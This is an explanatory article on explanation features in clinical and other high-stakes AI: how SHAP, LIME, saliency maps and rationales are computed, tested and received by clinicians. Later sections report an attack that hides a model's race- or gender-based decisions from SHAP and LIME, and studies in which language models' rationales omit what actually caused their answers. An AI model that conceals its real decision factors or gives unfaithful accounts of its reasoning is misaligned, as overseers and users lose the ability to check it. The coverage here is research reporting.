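# Costs and benefits of explanation features in high-stakes AI systems

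## What explanation features are and how to tell whether they help

An explanation feature is any part of an AI product that tells the user why the system gave a particular output or how it works in general. Many AI systems in hospitals, schools and public services now have one. The research field that builds and tests these features is called explainable AI, or XAI. The term dates back about half a century to the time of expert systems, programs that reasoned by explicit rules, and it came back into use with machine-learning models whose workings nobody can read directly.

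In December 2022, two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health began using COMPOSER, a neural network that scores each patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from vital signs, laboratory values and medical history. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold, an alert gives a warning and the model's top reasons for it, a typical explanation feature. The nurse can reply that she suspects no infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor at once. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses chose to notify a doctor in over half of their replies. In earlier testing, only about one alert in five was correct at this threshold, so a nurse has good reason to want more than the warning alone.

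*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis*, a retrospective study with a different model, gives an example of such a list of reasons. For one intensive-care patient, the model estimated a 0.84 probability of dying in hospital. Three factors raised the estimate: a very high ratio of C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation) to albumin (a blood protein that falls in severe illness), the top score of 3 on qSOFA (a quick bedside test for sepsis), and a lactate level of 4.1 millimoles per litre. The protein ratio contributed 0.31.

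A doctor who sees only the score of 0.84 can accept or reject it. If she also sees the three factors behind it, she can compare them with the patient. Much of the confusion about explanation features comes from mixing up whether the score improves decisions with whether this comparison does.

### The questions an explanation can answer

The three factors answer the question "why this score?", but users have other questions too. *Questioning the AI* (2020) argued that a suitable explanation depends on what the user wants to know, and introduced a bank of user questions. According to Liao and Varshney's *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), the study included interviews with 20 designers about 16 AI applications and collected more than 50 questions in nine groups. The main kinds of explanation correspond roughly to those questions as follows, with illustrative entries for the sepsis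 screen.

| The user's question | Kind of explanation | What a sepsis screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| Why this output? | Feature attribution: a score for each input showing how much it pushed the prediction up or down | Protein ratio, qSOFA and lactate, each with its share of the risk score |
| Why not another output, and what would change it? | Counterfactual explanation: the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output | "With a lactate below 2, no alert" |
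| Which cases are similar? | Example-based explanation | Earlier patients with similar values, and what became of them |
| How sure is the system? | Confidence explanation | The probability that this prediction is correct |
| How does it work in general? | Global explanation | The factors that weigh most across all patients |

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) uses nearly the same five categories for clinical software. For an image, a feature attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered most. A language model can also answer any of these questions with a written rationale in ordinary language. But *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe the plausible ones without checking their facts or logic.

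"Why not?" and "what would change it?" share a row because the same computation can serve both, but different people ask them. A doctor surprised by a high score wants to know what separates this patient from a low-risk one. Someone denied a benefit by a system wants to know the smallest change they can make that would reverse the decision, so it doesn't help to tell them they would qualify if they were ten years younger.

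The last row of the table concerns the whole model, while the other rows concern a single output. In the sepsis study, the three dominant factors across all patients were the protein ratio, qSOFA and the ratio of procalcitonin (another marker of infection) to white blood cells. Lactate, which helped to raise the score of the patient above, was not among them. A doctor may well want the general view when she first learns the system and the individual view when a patient's score looks odd.

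Explanations also differ in how they relate to the model. A neural network is too complex for anyone to follow from input to output, so developers usually add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes after training. Such an explanation approximates the model and can be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what drove the output. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly without a separate explanation. One example is the qSOFA test, which gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. Opaque models predict better in many tasks, but Liao and Varshney point out that interpretable ones can match them in many settings, especially on well-structured data with meaningful inputs.

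Medical imaging has mostly used post-hoc methods. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 29 studies on skin-cancer images, of which 27 used them. The paper also describes a problem with highlighting regions of an image. If the system diagnoses melanoma and marks the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there assumes that the system used it. She cannot know this, because the map shows where the model focused but not why.

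### Who uses an explanation

Explanations appeal to clinicians as a way to check whether a prediction is credible. In focus groups for *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*, healthcare providers did this by comparing the listed risk factors with their own medical knowledge. But clinicians may read too much into the list. *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* warns that a factor's contribution to the score does not show what causes the illness. A high contribution from lactate, for example, is not evidence that lowering lactate will save the patient. The paper also warns that credit can shift between two correlated inputs from one patient to the next.

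A teacher is in a similar position when software flags a pupil as likely to fail. An explanation can show her whether the flag came from missed homework or poor test results, which call for different conversations. But she has to read one for every flagged pupil, and she may start to think of pupils in the software's categories. Students can learn from an explanation that shows where their answer went wrong, but if it is fluent and false, they learn its mistake.

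Patients and other people subject to a decision mostly need grounds for questioning it or a way to change the outcome. A list of laboratory values in medical terms provides little of either, and it may make a disputable decision look settled.

Developers use explanations to find faults, and auditors use them to check for unequal treatment. Explanations can falsely reassure both groups. Liao and Varshney describe a study in which merely having explanations could make data scientists overconfident that a model was ready for deployment. They also report that novices gained less from explanations than experts did and were more likely to feel satisfied without having understood. So explanations may serve people worst when they are least able to check an AI system.

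### Why more trust is not in itself a benefit

Supporters of explanation features often promise that these features will increase trust. Trust is an attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice, and accuracy is whether the final decision is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that trust scores are a poor guide to whether people rely on a system in the right cases. Users can think highly of a system simply because it agrees with them, or have to use one they distrust.

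People's attitudes towards an AI system are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in their behaviour. Trust can also rise without good reason. Liao and Varshney cite an experiment with a nutrition recommender in which explanations that conveyed no useful information produced about as much trust as real ones.

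What matters is which advice people follow:

| | User follows the advice | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: good advice goes to waste |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance: the user adopts the error | Appropriate reliance on one's own judgement |

More trust tends to make people follow more of an AI's advice, both good and bad. In an invented example, an AI advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right on 80. A user who follows 70% of the advice, regardless of its quality, gets 62 decisions right, 56 by following good advice and 6 by ignoring bad advice. If an explanation raises her trust so that she follows 90%, she gets 74 right, 72 by following good advice and 2 by ignoring bad advice. Her accuracy rises although she is no better at spotting errors, and she adopts 18 of the AI's mistakes instead of 14. If the AI is right in only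 40 of the 100 cases, perhaps because the patients are unlike those in its training data, the same increase in trust reduces her correct decisions from 46 to 42.

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image Classification* (2020) found that twelve dermatologists raised their accuracy from 65.0% to 73.6% with AI support. However, when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer 39% of the time. The gain was worthwhile, but measuring only overall accuracy would have missed a fair amount of overreliance.

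Researchers have therefore built measures that keep the rows apart. In the usual experiment the participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice, then may revise. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023:

$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{wrong first answers that the user corrects after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that meet right advice}}$$

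$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers that the user keeps despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that meet wrong advice}}$$

Both ratios leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether the advice had any effect. An explanation that helped people tell good advice from bad would raise at least one ratio without lowering the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a tradeoff. Participants who saw similar examples followed correct advice more often than those who saw feature attributions, but they kept their own correct answers less often than participants who saw no explanation. The margins of error were wide (1.0 to 24.6% for the drop in self-reliance), so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

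*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern for written rationales. The rationales raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without a rationale and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against concluding from the gain that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. The gain looks much more like the increase from 62 to 74 in the invented example.

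Most of this work may not reflect how professionals use AI advice. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recruited lay people or crowd workers. In 20 of the 22, participants went through several steps, usually committing to an answer before they saw the advice, which the nurse with the sepsis alert never does.

### Three groups, and the pair that matters

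An experiment to find out what an explanation adds needs up to three groups: people who decide alone, people who see the AI's output without an explanation, and people who see the output with an explanation. The difference between the first two groups' results measures the value of the prediction, and only the difference between the last two isolates the value of the explanation. Comparing people who decide alone with people who have both the output and the explanation combines the two values, so a favourable result may be due entirely to the prediction.

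The San Diego sepsis study reported an impressive result for an alert that gave nurses both a warning and the reasons for it. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% of sepsis patients would have died in hospital without the alert; 9.5% did. But they compared the months before the alert with the months after it, and no nurse received the warning without the reasons. The study therefore can't show whether the reasons contributed to the fall of 1.9 percentage points, and Boussina and colleagues don't claim that it does. It is a mistake to cite the study as proof that explanations save lives, because it didn't compare warnings with and without reasons.

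In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) made the right comparison by testing 76 dermatologists with the AI's diagnosis alone and then with explanations added. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles) rose by 2.8 points, from 79.9% to 82.7%. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the dermatologists had already seen the same images without explanations.

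For that reason, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies with separate groups and excluded experiments in which the same people went through several conditions. Pooling requires a common unit, and Haag used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. A g of 0 means no difference, and a g of 0.5 means that the average member of one group outscored about 69% of the other, if scores follow a bell curve.

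People given AI advice with an explanation outperformed unaided people by a g of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but outperformed people given only the AI's prediction by just 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). On the same bell-curve reading, the average participant with explanations scored higher than about 70% of those who worked alone and about 54% of those who had only the prediction, where 50% would mean no advantage. The larger figure mostly reflects the benefit of the prediction, so a vendor who quotes it as the benefit of explanations overstates what they add.

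## How explanations are computed and when they misdescribe the model

A doctor who checks the explanation for a sepsis score against her patient's condition assumes that it lists the factors that actually produced the score. It may not, and how inaccurate it is depends partly on how the developers computed it. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) describes SHAP and LIME as the most common methods in practice. SHAP has the firmer mathematical basis, and readers can work through a small example by hand.

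### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among players according to what each one adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed them as a common measure for explaining predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In a model that predicts patient risk, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average risk.

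Suppose a model uses only lactate and age. It predicts a risk of 10% when it knows neither value for a patient, 22% when it knows only her lactate, 16% when it knows only her age, and 34% when it knows both. Together the two inputs raise the risk by 24 points, but what each one adds depends on which comes first:

| Order | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 22 − 10 = 12 | 34 − 22 = 12 |
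| Age first, then lactate | 34 − 16 = 18 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 15 | 9 |

The shares of 15 points for lactate and 9 for age add up to the 24-point rise. On its own, lactate adds 12 points and age adds 6, for a total of 18. The other 6 points arise because this patient has both risk factors, and SHAP splits them equally. A doctor who reads "age: 9 points" cannot tell that 3 of those points depend on the lactate.

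For any number of inputs, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $f(S)$ is the model's prediction given only the inputs in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. For lactate, $S$ is either empty or contains only age, and both fractions are one half, so the formula gives ½(22 − 10) + ½(34 − 16) = 15.

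Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP is the only way of giving each input one additive share that has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. SHAP owes its standing mainly to this result, but the result takes $f(S)$ as given, and someone has to decide what $f(S)$ means. Most models cannot run with the age missing, so the software fills the gap with ages from other patients. It usually treats age as unrelated to everything else, which can create patients who could not exist. The alternative is to fill in only ages that fit the known values, but then an input that the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites earlier work arguing that the two choices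 suit different questions and that neither is right for every purpose.

### What the computation costs

Each $f(S)$ is a separate prediction. Every input is either in the subset or out of it, so $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. The two inputs in the example need four predictions, ten inputs need 1,024, and twenty need over a million. One of the medical datasets in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) has 333 inputs, so its number of subsets has 101 digits.

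KernelSHAP, which works with any model, runs the model on a sample of the subsets and fits a linear equation to the results, with one coefficient per input. The coefficients are the estimated shares. The fit gives a subset of $s$ inputs the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

With four inputs, a subset of one or three inputs has a weight of 0.25, and a subset of two has a weight of 0.125. Subsets that contain only one input or lack only one get the most weight, and they show that input's effect most directly.

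Patel reports how long KernelSHAP took to explain a model that uses 12 inputs from US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For each explanation, KernelSHAP drew 1,500 subsets of the inputs, out of 4,096 possible, and filled in the missing inputs with values from 40 other people, which required about 60,000 evaluations of the model. One explanation took roughly 2.5 seconds. That is fast enough for one patient at a bedside, but explaining the predictions for all 16,281 people in the test set would take more than 11 hours, and Patel explained only 120 of them.

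TreeSHAP removes most of this computation for models built from decision trees. A tree reaches its prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions, so the algorithm can count the subsets that lead to each endpoint as it goes through the tree, without running the model on every subset. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney disease data, and over three years to separate out joint effects such as the 6 points above. TreeSHAP gives exact values with no sampling noise. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) describes later versions that are faster because they use graphics processors, stored intermediate results or better algebra. Computing time is therefore rarely a reason to go without SHAP values for a risk score built from trees.

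Language models have no comparable shortcut. Rawal and colleagues explained a model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts, and the average SHAP explanation took 22 minutes on a computer without a graphics processor. They were promoting a rival method, which learns from the system's past predictions. It took about 19 minutes for the first explanation and less than a ten-thousandth of a second for each one after that. Better hardware would make SHAP faster but would not reduce the number of model runs. By default, SHAP needs 500 extra runs per explanation and LIME needs 5,000, and with a commercial language model each run is a paid request.

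### LIME, saliency maps, counterfactuals and rationales

LIME makes altered copies of a case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It alters a text by removing words and an image by replacing small patches with the average of their surroundings. KernelSHAP uses the same kind of regression with different weights. Because LIME's designers chose its weights by judgement, its feature scores need not add up to the prediction, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to check whether an explanation is complete. LIME can also be slow, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) found it much slower than TreeSHAP on a tree-based model.

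A saliency map usually starts from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing the gradient for all pixels takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training. Grad-CAM, a popular variant in medical imaging, uses a late layer of the network and gives a coarser map. These methods need the network's weights, which sellers of commercial language models don't normally provide.

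Counterfactual search tries changes to the inputs until the output flips, then keeps the smallest change that works. Suppose the sepsis model raises an alert above 20%, and a normal value has the same effect as an unknown one. The patient's predicted risk would then fall from 34% to 16% with a normal lactate and to 22% with a typical age, so only the change in lactate would cancel the alert. Anyone with access to the model can check such a statement with one more run, but a SHAP value can't be checked this way. However, many changes would usually flip an output, and calling one the smallest requires a common scale for inputs such as lactate and age.

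A written rationale requires output tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) instead of model runs. In *ProfileXAI* (2025), a language model turned the results of SHAP, LIME or Anchor into prose. Anchor searches for a short rule that is sufficient for the prediction. Among the explanations written for engineers, those based on Anchor were the shortest, averaging 1,131 tokens with a spread larger than the average. Rationales of this type inherit any errors in the numbers they describe. More often, a language model writes a reason for its own answer.

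| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Extra work per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | The case, background cases and a model to query | Each input's share of the prediction | Hundreds or thousands of model runs |
| TreeSHAP | The case and the decision trees | The same shares, computed exactly | A calculation on the trees |
| LIME | The case and a model to query | Coefficients of a local linear equation | 5,000 model runs by default |
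| Saliency map | The image and the network's weights | A map of influential regions | One backward pass, or dozens if the method averages several maps |
| Counterfactual search | The case, a model to query and the permitted changes | The smallest change found that flips the output | No fixed number of runs; more inputs mean a longer search |
| Written rationale | The case and an instruction to explain | A reason in ordinary language | From a few dozen tokens to over a thousand |

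Good figures for the energy used by one explanation are scarce. *Reproducibility Study of "XRec"* (2025), which tested a system that explains recommendations in words, reports emissions equivalent to 35.84 kilograms of carbon dioxide, about as much as driving 336 kilometres in an average new car. That total covers all the experiments, including training, so it doesn't show the emissions from a single explanation. For commercial language models, Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that the impact of a query varies with the data centre, the local grid and even the time of day, and that only the companies have complete information. The number of model runs is probably the best available guide to an explanation's energy use. If each run takes about as much computation as the original prediction, an explanation that needs 500 runs uses roughly 500 times as much energy.

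### Different methods give different reasons

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently and both be correct. In the lactate example, a method that removes one input at a time would assign 34 − 16 = 18 points to lactate and 34 − 22 = 12 to age. These figures are as correct as SHAP's 15 and 9, but they measure how much the prediction would fall without each input, and they add up to 30 points instead of 24.

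Both methods rank lactate first in this example, but with more inputs, the rankings diverge too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal-risk data with seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position for less than a tenth of their top eleven words. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored patches of the image (a rank correlation of 0.90), but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, were practically uncorrelated (0.001).

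Practitioners had no good way to choose between the conflicting explanations. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses showed that the practitioner either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. When one of the conflicting explanations came from KernelSHAP, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time.

More recent work on medical text finds much the same. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) applied five explanation methods to a language model that sorts medical abstracts by topic. It measured the overlap between two methods as the number of words that both highlighted, divided by the number that at least one did. SHAP and LIME agreed best, with a mean overlap of 0.31, or about five shared words between two lists of ten. SHAP and a method based on the model's attention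 (its internal weighting of words) had a mean overlap of 0.19, or about three shared words. The methods agreed less when the model was unsure, which is when a doctor has most use for an explanation. When no clinical term stood out, the methods spread credit to minor grammatical words, and the overlap between one pair fell to 0.036.

Explanation methods can also disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction. Rawal and colleagues describe a diabetes model that gives a 30-year-old patient a risk of 23.5%. Her glucose level lowers the risk most according to both SHAP and their own method, but her age raises it according to SHAP and lowers it according to theirs. SHAP estimates how the prediction changes when age moves from its average to 30, while their method estimates how someone should revise a guess about the prediction on learning that the patient is 30. A doctor who saw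 only one of these charts would have no reason to suspect that the methods disagree.

The paper also argues that SHAP and LIME give the wrong importance to age, because both methods still gave it some importance after the data was altered so that age had no correlation with diabetes. This is a fair objection to using them for discoveries about diabetes. It is weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model, because the model may well have still used age in combination with other inputs. In that case, SHAP and LIME were right to give age some importance.

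### Testing whether an explanation depends on the model

Since disagreement alone doesn't show which explanation is wrong, researchers have looked for tests that a faithful method should pass. In the best-known test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. This erased everything the network had learned, so a saliency map that described its reasoning should have changed completely by the end. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same throughout.

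The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that these two methods act essentially as edge detectors. Guided BackProp discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which leaves mostly the outlines of the image. On a chest X-ray, such a map could trace the edge of a lung and look convincing even if the network had learned nothing about pneumonia. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a second test, which trains one network on correct labels and another on shuffled labels, then compares their maps. In *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), GradCAM's maps of pneumonia X-rays changed the most under both kinds of randomisation.

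*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task distorts the results of these tests. On tasks designed to remove this influence, guided and plain backpropagation did equally well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results depend on how the tester randomises the weights. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still misdescribe the model. A failure on the developer's own images is still a good reason not to show that map to radiologists.

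Another simple test is to run the same method twice. KernelSHAP and LIME both sample at random, so their results vary even when the model and input stay the same. Patel repeated each explanation and found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP. He then rounded people's ages into a few broad bands before the model received them, a routine step in preparing data. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for between 45% and 94%, the prediction stayed the same while the SHAP value for age moved more than it almost ever did between repeated runs. Part of that movement is legitimate, because the model received a different age. The ranking of inputs hardly changed, and the top three stayed the same. On the evidence of this one dataset, then, a ranked list of factors is safer to display than exact contributions.

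*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three networks for diagnosing lung cancer. Their predictions were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, but their LIME maps correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. The networks may have reached the same diagnoses from different parts of the image, but the LIME maps may also have been noisy. Comparing two LIME runs on the same network would help to tell these possibilities apart.

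Researchers can also measure how much of the model an explanation captures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned each method's explanations into a stand-in for the model and checked how well it reproduced the model's predictions on new cases. SHAP did best and LIME worst, and the gap between them was about a quarter of the variation in the predictions. *ProfileXAI* also rated SHAP more faithful than LIME, but less robust. The robustness result need not contradict Patel, because a method can give steady results for one patient but quite different ones for two similar patients.

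Explanations can be much less accurate when a developer deliberately hides how a model decides than they are for ordinary models. Rawal and colleagues recreated an attack in which a model decides by race or gender in real cases, but not in the artificial cases that SHAP and LIME generate. In nine of ten experiments, each method ranked the true reason as most important in at most 5% of explanations.

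One common test compares explanations with human judgments of what matters, which doesn't measure faithfulness to the model. For the Indian court model, Rawal and colleagues compared the highlighted passages with those that law students had marked as important. Random highlighting scored 0.47, LIME 0.62, SHAP 0.74 and their own method 0.77. They acknowledge that agreeing more with the students doesn't necessarily make an explanation better. If the model had relied on something absurd, a faithful explanation would have scored badly. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) add that automatic measures of explanation quality are hard to compare and may not match what people prefer.

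### Rationales that leave out the cause

A language model produces its rationale in the same way as any other text, and nothing forces that text to describe the computation behind the answer. Researchers can test whether it does by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so current rates may well differ.

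Matton and colleagues used a similar idea on medical exam questions in *Walk the Talk?* (2025). They changed one piece of information at a time, such as a symptom, to see which changes affected the model's answers. They then compared these with the factors the model's explanations presented as decisive. Some explanations were misleading about which clinical evidence had affected the answers.

Omissions like these are harder to notice than a bad saliency map. A doctor may question a map that highlights the corner of an X-ray, but she has no obvious reason to question a fluent paragraph that cites the patient's fever and white cell count, even if the model relied on a colleague's guess in the notes. She could check by removing the guess and running the model again, but few people will do that during a shift.

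### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She argued mainly that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right for 90% of people, the other 10% receive a wrong one and can't tell. Explaining a short scoring rule, by contrast, requires no extra model runs or faithfulness test.

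Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are less accurate. Her best-known example involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS draws on more than 130 pieces of information, but a rule that fits in a few lines and uses only age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as well.

Many researchers still assume that readable models are typically less accurate. Altukhi, Pradhan and Aljohani (2025) state this in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Latest Advancements in XAI*, but they cite it as background and don't test it. *Explainable AI for Trees* compared models on three medical datasets, and on all three, ensembles of decision trees predicted better than both linear models and neural networks. An ensemble of hundreds of trees is not readable, so in this comparison readability meant lower accuracy,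 at least for the linear models that the paper tested.

The same paper makes a less familiar objection to simple models. In its simulation, deaths depended only on age and body mass index. As the effect of body mass index became more curved, a linear model, which can only fit straight lines, began to give weight to irrelevant inputs to make up for the poor fit. Its coefficients were easy to read and described the model faithfully, but they gave a false picture of what raised the risk of death. Rudin could answer that a scoring rule with cut-offs, or a model that fits a separate curve for each input, would have avoided the problem and remained readable.

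Rudin's case for interpretable models is weakest for images and free text. A single pixel, unlike a lactate level, means nothing by itself, and "no evidence of" reverses the meaning of a word such as "pneumonia" that follows it. A short rule over pixels or words therefore loses much of what a neural network can detect. Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that classify a new image by comparing parts of it with stored examples. These networks do use the examples they display, but a person still has to work out which features made two patches count as similar.

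For tables of laboratory values or school records, a developer can fit both a readable model and an opaque one and compare how well they predict. If the readable model predicts about as well, the developer has little reason to accept an opaque model and an approximate explanation of it. For X-rays and clinical notes, developers often don't have that choice, and the hospital has to decide whether an explanation that may misdescribe the model is better than none.

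## Effects on clinicians' trust and behaviour

An imperfect explanation may be better or worse than none, depending on how clinicians respond to it. Much of the research has addressed the simpler question of whether explanations make clinicians trust an AI system more. Rosenbacke and three co-authors searched two databases in March 2023 for studies that tested this with practising clinicians. They screened 778 records and kept 10. Explanations raised trust in five studies, had no effect in two, and raised or lowered it depending on the explanation in another two. The remaining study was inconclusive.

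Several of the five positive results are weak. In the largest study, a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who considered AI results more explainable were also more inclined to trust and use them. Both opinions came from the same people, so a general liking for AI could account for the association. In another study, pathologists looked at images in which the system had highlighted regions, and 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust. Comparing them with pathologists who saw no highlighting would have given better evidence than their own impressions. A third study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. The review rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten studies.

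One of the studies that found no effect is more informative because it measured diagnostic accuracy as well as trust. In it, 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine reviewed X-rays with and without annotations. The annotations had little or no effect on trust in either group, but the doctors who were not radiologists diagnosed more accurately when the X-rays were annotated.

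Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies, not all of them medical, and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Explainability is therefore associated with about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they use, a moderate correlation starts at 0.3.

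The narrow confidence interval applies to the average, and the individual studies differed much more. Chance does not account for about 78% of the variation in their results. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If those correlations are normally distributed, 95% of them lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38. So explainability is almost unrelated to trust in some settings and appreciably related to it in others. A correlation also can't show that explanations caused the trust, since people who already trust a system may judge its explanations more favourably.

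Clinicians mostly give favourable opinions of explanations when researchers ask. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 evaluations of explanation features in clinical software, and classes clinicians' views as positive in 20, neutral in 11 and negative in none. The lack of negative results is somewhat suspicious, because the studies typically had fewer than 25 clinicians and in many of them the team that asked for opinions had also built the tool.

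Clinicians also trust tools for reasons other than explanations. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* (Tun, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, 16 of them purely qualitative, and found eight recurring themes, including transparency, training, ease of use, reliability and validation. In one study, ten primary care clinicians discussed a tool for choosing depression treatments. Their trust depended on whether randomised trials had validated the tool, whether other clinicians used it and how much training they had received. Doctors who trust a tool on these grounds may not need an explanation for each recommendation.

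Clinicians may also be wrong about what would make them trust an AI system. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* found that explanations did not significantly improve trust or reliance among clinicians estimating gestational age from medical images.

### How researchers measure trust

Trust has at least two components. *Explainable recommendation* (Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes cognition-based trust, a judgement that the system is understandable, reliable and competent, from affect-based trust, a feeling of faith in it or attachment to it. A doctor who cannot understand a system may still have faith in it because it has worked well for her for a year. Explanations mainly address cognition-based trust. All ten studies in Rosenbacke's review measured cognition-based trust, and only two also looked at affect-based trust.

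Even studies of the same component used different questions and scales. One study of 13 radiologists used their confidence in their own readings of knee scans as a proxy for trust, and did not record their opinions of the AI. That confidence may not reflect trust, since a radiologist can be confident because the fracture is obvious as well as because the AI agreed with her.

Other studies measure behaviour, and each measure has its own blind spot. Raees and Papangelis describe several of them:

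| Measure | What researchers record | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Answers to statements about the system, on a numbered scale | Whether the person follows the advice |
| Confidence rating | How sure people are of their decision | Whether the AI or their own knowledge made them sure |
| Agreement fraction | How often the final decision matches the advice | Whether they would have decided the same way alone |
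| Switch fraction | How often people change their first answer after seeing the advice | Whether they were right to change it |
| Weight of advice | How far an answer moves towards the advice | Whether the advice was good |

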